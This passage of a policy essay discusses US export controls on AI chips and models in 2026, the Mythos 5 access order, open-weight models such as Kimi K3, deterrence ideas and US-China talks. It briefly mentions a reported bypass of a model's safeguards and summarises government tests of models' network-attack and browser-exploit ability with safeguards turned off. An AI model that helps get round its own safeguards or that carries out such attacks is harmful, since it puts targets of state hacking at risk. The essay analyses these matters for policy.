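In May 2026, BIS closed one way around the controls with guidance that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence even if the company itself is outside China (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). The November rule covers computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Total processing performance is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s. BIS had approved nearly 200 times as many chips for Tencent alone. Data centres already above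 the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers, and it formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule.

China can still apply for H200s in December 2026, since Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes does not include the review policy for those chips. Newer chips remain off limits, and renting large amounts of computing power abroad requires American permission. BIS is taking comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027.

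The argument for denying rivals these chips is that few companies can make them, so they are hard to replace. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that a group of senators cited estimates that China's best AI is six to nine months behind America's. BIS also gave cyber operations and disinformation as reasons for the November rule, so preventing misuse is now one of the stated aims.

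Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues against treating chips as a permanent chokepoint, because developers adapt their methods, enforcement has gaps and a grey market is growing. According to Brookings, China is also trying to make nearly every part of its own chip supply chain. For misuse, a more important weakness is that hacking with a frontier model does not take the huge number of chips needed to train one. The Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 ran on rented access to Claude. Denying China chips may slow its progress toward better models and limit how many operations it can run at once, but it does little to stop a state from misusing a model it can already access.

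Renting out chips may also give more leverage than selling them. The owner of a data centre can watch for misuse and cut off a customer the same day, whereas nobody can recall a chip once it is sold. By restricting rentals, the November rule limits the tie that would be easiest to withdraw. However, an owner in a third country may not look closely at a large customer, and the American government may never learn of the misuse.

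### Deterrence and nonproliferation in *Superintelligence Strategy*

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed one policy for great powers and another for "rogue actors", their term for terrorist groups and small pariah states. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

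"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that great powers rely on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which is modelled on nuclear deterrence. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project by covertly degrading its training runs or even attacking its data centres. They think this already roughly describes the position of the United States and China, because such projects are fairly easy to sabotage. To keep this deterrence stable, they recommend clear warnings about how each side would escalate, more openness about data centres, and building them far from cities.

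This kind of deterrence relies on fear of sabotage rather than loss of trade, and it could work against economic restraint. Each side must be able to damage the other's computing infrastructure, so both have a reason to plant the kind of access that makes Volt Typhoon dangerous. Economic ties would also make the threat harder to believe. Companies worldwide depend on American data centres, so a Chinese attack on those centres would damage China's own customers.

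Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that a state that fears for its survival would accept that damage. In the calculation B > D + p × q × S, B (the gain from acting) might then be 1,000 instead of 10 or 30, and a trade loss of 100 would not deter the state. If they are right, trade restrains states least when they fear for their survival.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, suggest that the United States could reassure its rivals by making it costly to break a promise not to threaten their survival. Lost trade could be one such cost. But they note that if AI makes a country vastly richer, sums that look large now may look trivial later. A rival may also doubt that the next government would keep the promise. They think reassurance is more feasible if rivals are unsure whether AI will bring dominance.

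Hendrycks and colleagues propose a nonproliferation policy to keep advanced AI from rogue actors, as governments do with uranium. Governments would track advanced chips and stop smuggling, companies would protect their model weights, and developers would build in safeguards against malicious use. This approach does not depend on fear of punishment, so it can work against a state with nothing to lose.

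Protecting model files matters a great deal in North Korea's case, because its hackers are expert thieves and a stolen frontier model would work without the developer's consent. Tracking chips would help less, since a hacking group needs few of them. The category of small pariah states leaves out most of the states that have misused AI so far, because Russia and China are not small and the United Arab Emirates is not a pariah.

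### Restricting foreign access to models, June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

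Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter of 26 June that exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Foreign customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day, with tighter safeguards.

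The U.S. government feared that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit Anthropic's models, according to Reuters' account of the letter, summarised in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026). Another company had reported a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Tech Policy Press mentions another possible reason for the controls, a single-source report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

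The order mostly affected the wrong people. Anthropic did not offer Claude in China or Russia, so hackers there could reach it only by hiding who they were. The order ended open access for American customers and for foreign businesses and governments, many of them in allied countries. The Harvard Law Review calls it odd that the order relied on a rule about military intelligence in a few named countries, yet covered nearly all foreigners. The order also could not restrain any government from hacking, because it did not threaten to cut off access in response.

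The order did show that the United States can withdraw a model within hours. By comparison, sanctions for the SolarWinds espionage took about four months, and European sanctions for the attack on Poland took six and a half months. A narrower version of the order might therefore be a useful penalty for a state that relies openly on American models. The Emirates is the clearest candidate, since its officials ran an influence operation with Claude and it has built its AI industry around American technology.

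The licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ended in June and has not been replaced, and the November chip rule removed the export category for model files. But an executive order of 2 June created a voluntary process through which companies work with the government before releasing frontier models. Tech Policy Press calls the combined result a de facto licensing regime. Foreign customers could therefore be cut off, with no published rule on how to avoid it.

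### Open-weight models as a limit on leverage

Sixteen days after the United States lifted the order, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers set during training). It planned to publish the model's files within two weeks. *Sovereign by necessity* summarises a test of the model's hacking ability by British and American government institutes.

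| Test | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |
| Recent browser flaws (41) on which the model gained full control | 0 | 20 on average |

The testers had turned off safeguards on the closed models, so an ordinary customer would get less from them than the table suggests. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

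A state threatened with losing access to a closed model stands to lose only the difference in value between that model and the best free substitute. If it values the closed model at 10 and an open-weight one at 6, it would lose 4. The open-weight model Kimi K3 is far behind closed models on the hardest hacking tasks, so the difference is still substantial, but open-weight models have been catching up.

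Open-weight models weaken chip controls too, because another company has already done the training. At half a byte to one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 needs 1.4 to 2.8 terabytes of memory, about what 10 to 20 H200s hold. A smuggler could move that many chips in a few crates. Running thousands of agents at once would take many more chips, so chip controls could still limit the scale of an operation.

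Using this leverage may also drive customers away. *Sovereign by necessity* compares the June order with GPS, whose civilian signal the United States once deliberately degraded and could still deny in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars building or restoring their own satellite navigation systems. CEPA argues that the order has already sent European and Asian customers looking for less erratic suppliers, and that open-weight models attract them because no country can suddenly ban their use. Later American governments may therefore have fewer customers to threaten.

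A government can still restrict models that a company has yet to publish. In July 2026 there were reports that the United States was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, and companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta signed a statement defending open models. China could also tell its own companies to stop publishing, for example if someone used a Chinese model against Chinese interests. Neither government can withdraw files people have already downloaded.

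### Talks between the United States and China

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that all nations have an interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists. That interest should survive even a trade war, but the US and Chinese governments did little about it until the autumn of 2026. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, their official talks on AI had largely stalled by May, and they meant different things by "AI safety". Chinese officials were mostly concerned with practical matters such as chip restrictions and content rules.

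Trump and Xi met at the White House in late September and launched a dialogue on AI. They agreed only to continue the dialogue and to discuss a way to notify each other of incidents, according to Mills's *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026). On 19 November they met again in Shenzhen and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The American rule on renting computing power took effect the same day. China condemned the controls as economic coercion but did not leave the talks.

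China has its own reasons to fear criminals who use AI. The Changsha hackers whom Anthropic described mainly targeted victims in China, and criminals anywhere can use Chinese open-weight models to attack Chinese companies. A notification channel could also help each government distinguish a criminal attack from a state attack before responding.

The shared interest weakens when criminals are useful to one of the two governments or cause trouble mainly for the other. China could easily show that it takes criminal misuse seriously by arresting the Chinese launderers who cash out North Korea's stolen cryptocurrency. If China agreed to general principles but left the launderers alone, the talks would do little to reduce misuse.

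### Targeted sanctions and sanctions relief

Sanctions do little to an intelligence service, but they can do more to the private people it depends on, who may have something to lose even when their government does not. A launderer needs banks and exchanges, and a contractor may want foreign customers or a job abroad. North Korea profits from stealing cryptocurrency only if others convert it, so the people who do this are probably a better target than the hackers.

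The opposite approach would ease sanctions on a state so that it had something to lose. It would need to be large to stop North Korea's thefts. Suppose partners offered trade worth R a year to the North Korean government and promised to withdraw it after another theft. The offer works only if

p × q × (1 − c) × R > yearly gain from theft

where p and q are the chances of discovery and of a response, as before, and c is the chance that the partners would have withdrawn the trade anyway. With p at 0.95, q at 0.5 and c at 0.3, R must be about three times the gain. Deterring the $2 billion of thefts in 2025 would take an offer worth about $6 billion a year. If the hackers keep $4 billion from 2026, it would take about $12 billion, which is more than all of North Korea's recorded trade in 2014, imports included.

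These inputs are guesses, but they show why relief would work better if exchanges were also more secure, since halving what the hackers can steal halves the offer needed. A believable promise matters as much, because raising q to 0.9 and lowering c to 0.1 cuts the multiple from 3 to 1.3.

That promise would be hard to make. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 even though international inspectors had found that Iran was complying with its nuclear limits, so other governments have reason to set c high. Relief also gives a government money it may spend on weapons. Offering relief in stages would limit that risk, but the early stages might be too small to change anything.

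### Would more exclusion create more outsiders?

Broad restrictions may gradually produce the kind of state they are meant to contain, because a state that loses access to chips, models or markets has less left to lose. It may also have more reason to steal what it can no longer buy, which would fit Yoo and Lee's estimate that espionage against a country is about 2.5 times higher when that country imposes export sanctions.

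The usual reply is that trading with rivals helps arm them. Europe's purchases of Russian fuel from 2014 to 2021 did not prevent Russia's NotPetya attack, and they helped fund the state that launched it. Selling a rival advanced chips arms it more directly than buying its fuel does.

The reply is strong for goods that add to a state's ability to attack and much weaker for goods that mainly make its people better off. Selling China aircraft parts, soybeans or banking services gives it something to lose without improving its hackers' tools much. The distinction is imperfect, because any trade brings in tax revenue, but it is a reason to keep controls narrow.

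The risk of creating outsiders is most serious with countries that are not yet excluded. North Korea has little access left to lose, and Russia lost most of its trade with Europe because of a war. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand are trading economies that now need American licences because restricted goods might pass through them. If they respond by building their data centres with Chinese chips and open-weight models, the United States will have less to withhold from them later.

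The November rule could still become a restraint on misuse, because BIS can attach conditions to licences. BIS could state that a destructive attack on a power grid would end the licences, and that a Chinese company would otherwise keep its access for a fixed number of years. China would then have something specific to lose and reason to believe that good conduct would preserve it. The threat would last only until Chinese chips were good enough to replace American ones.
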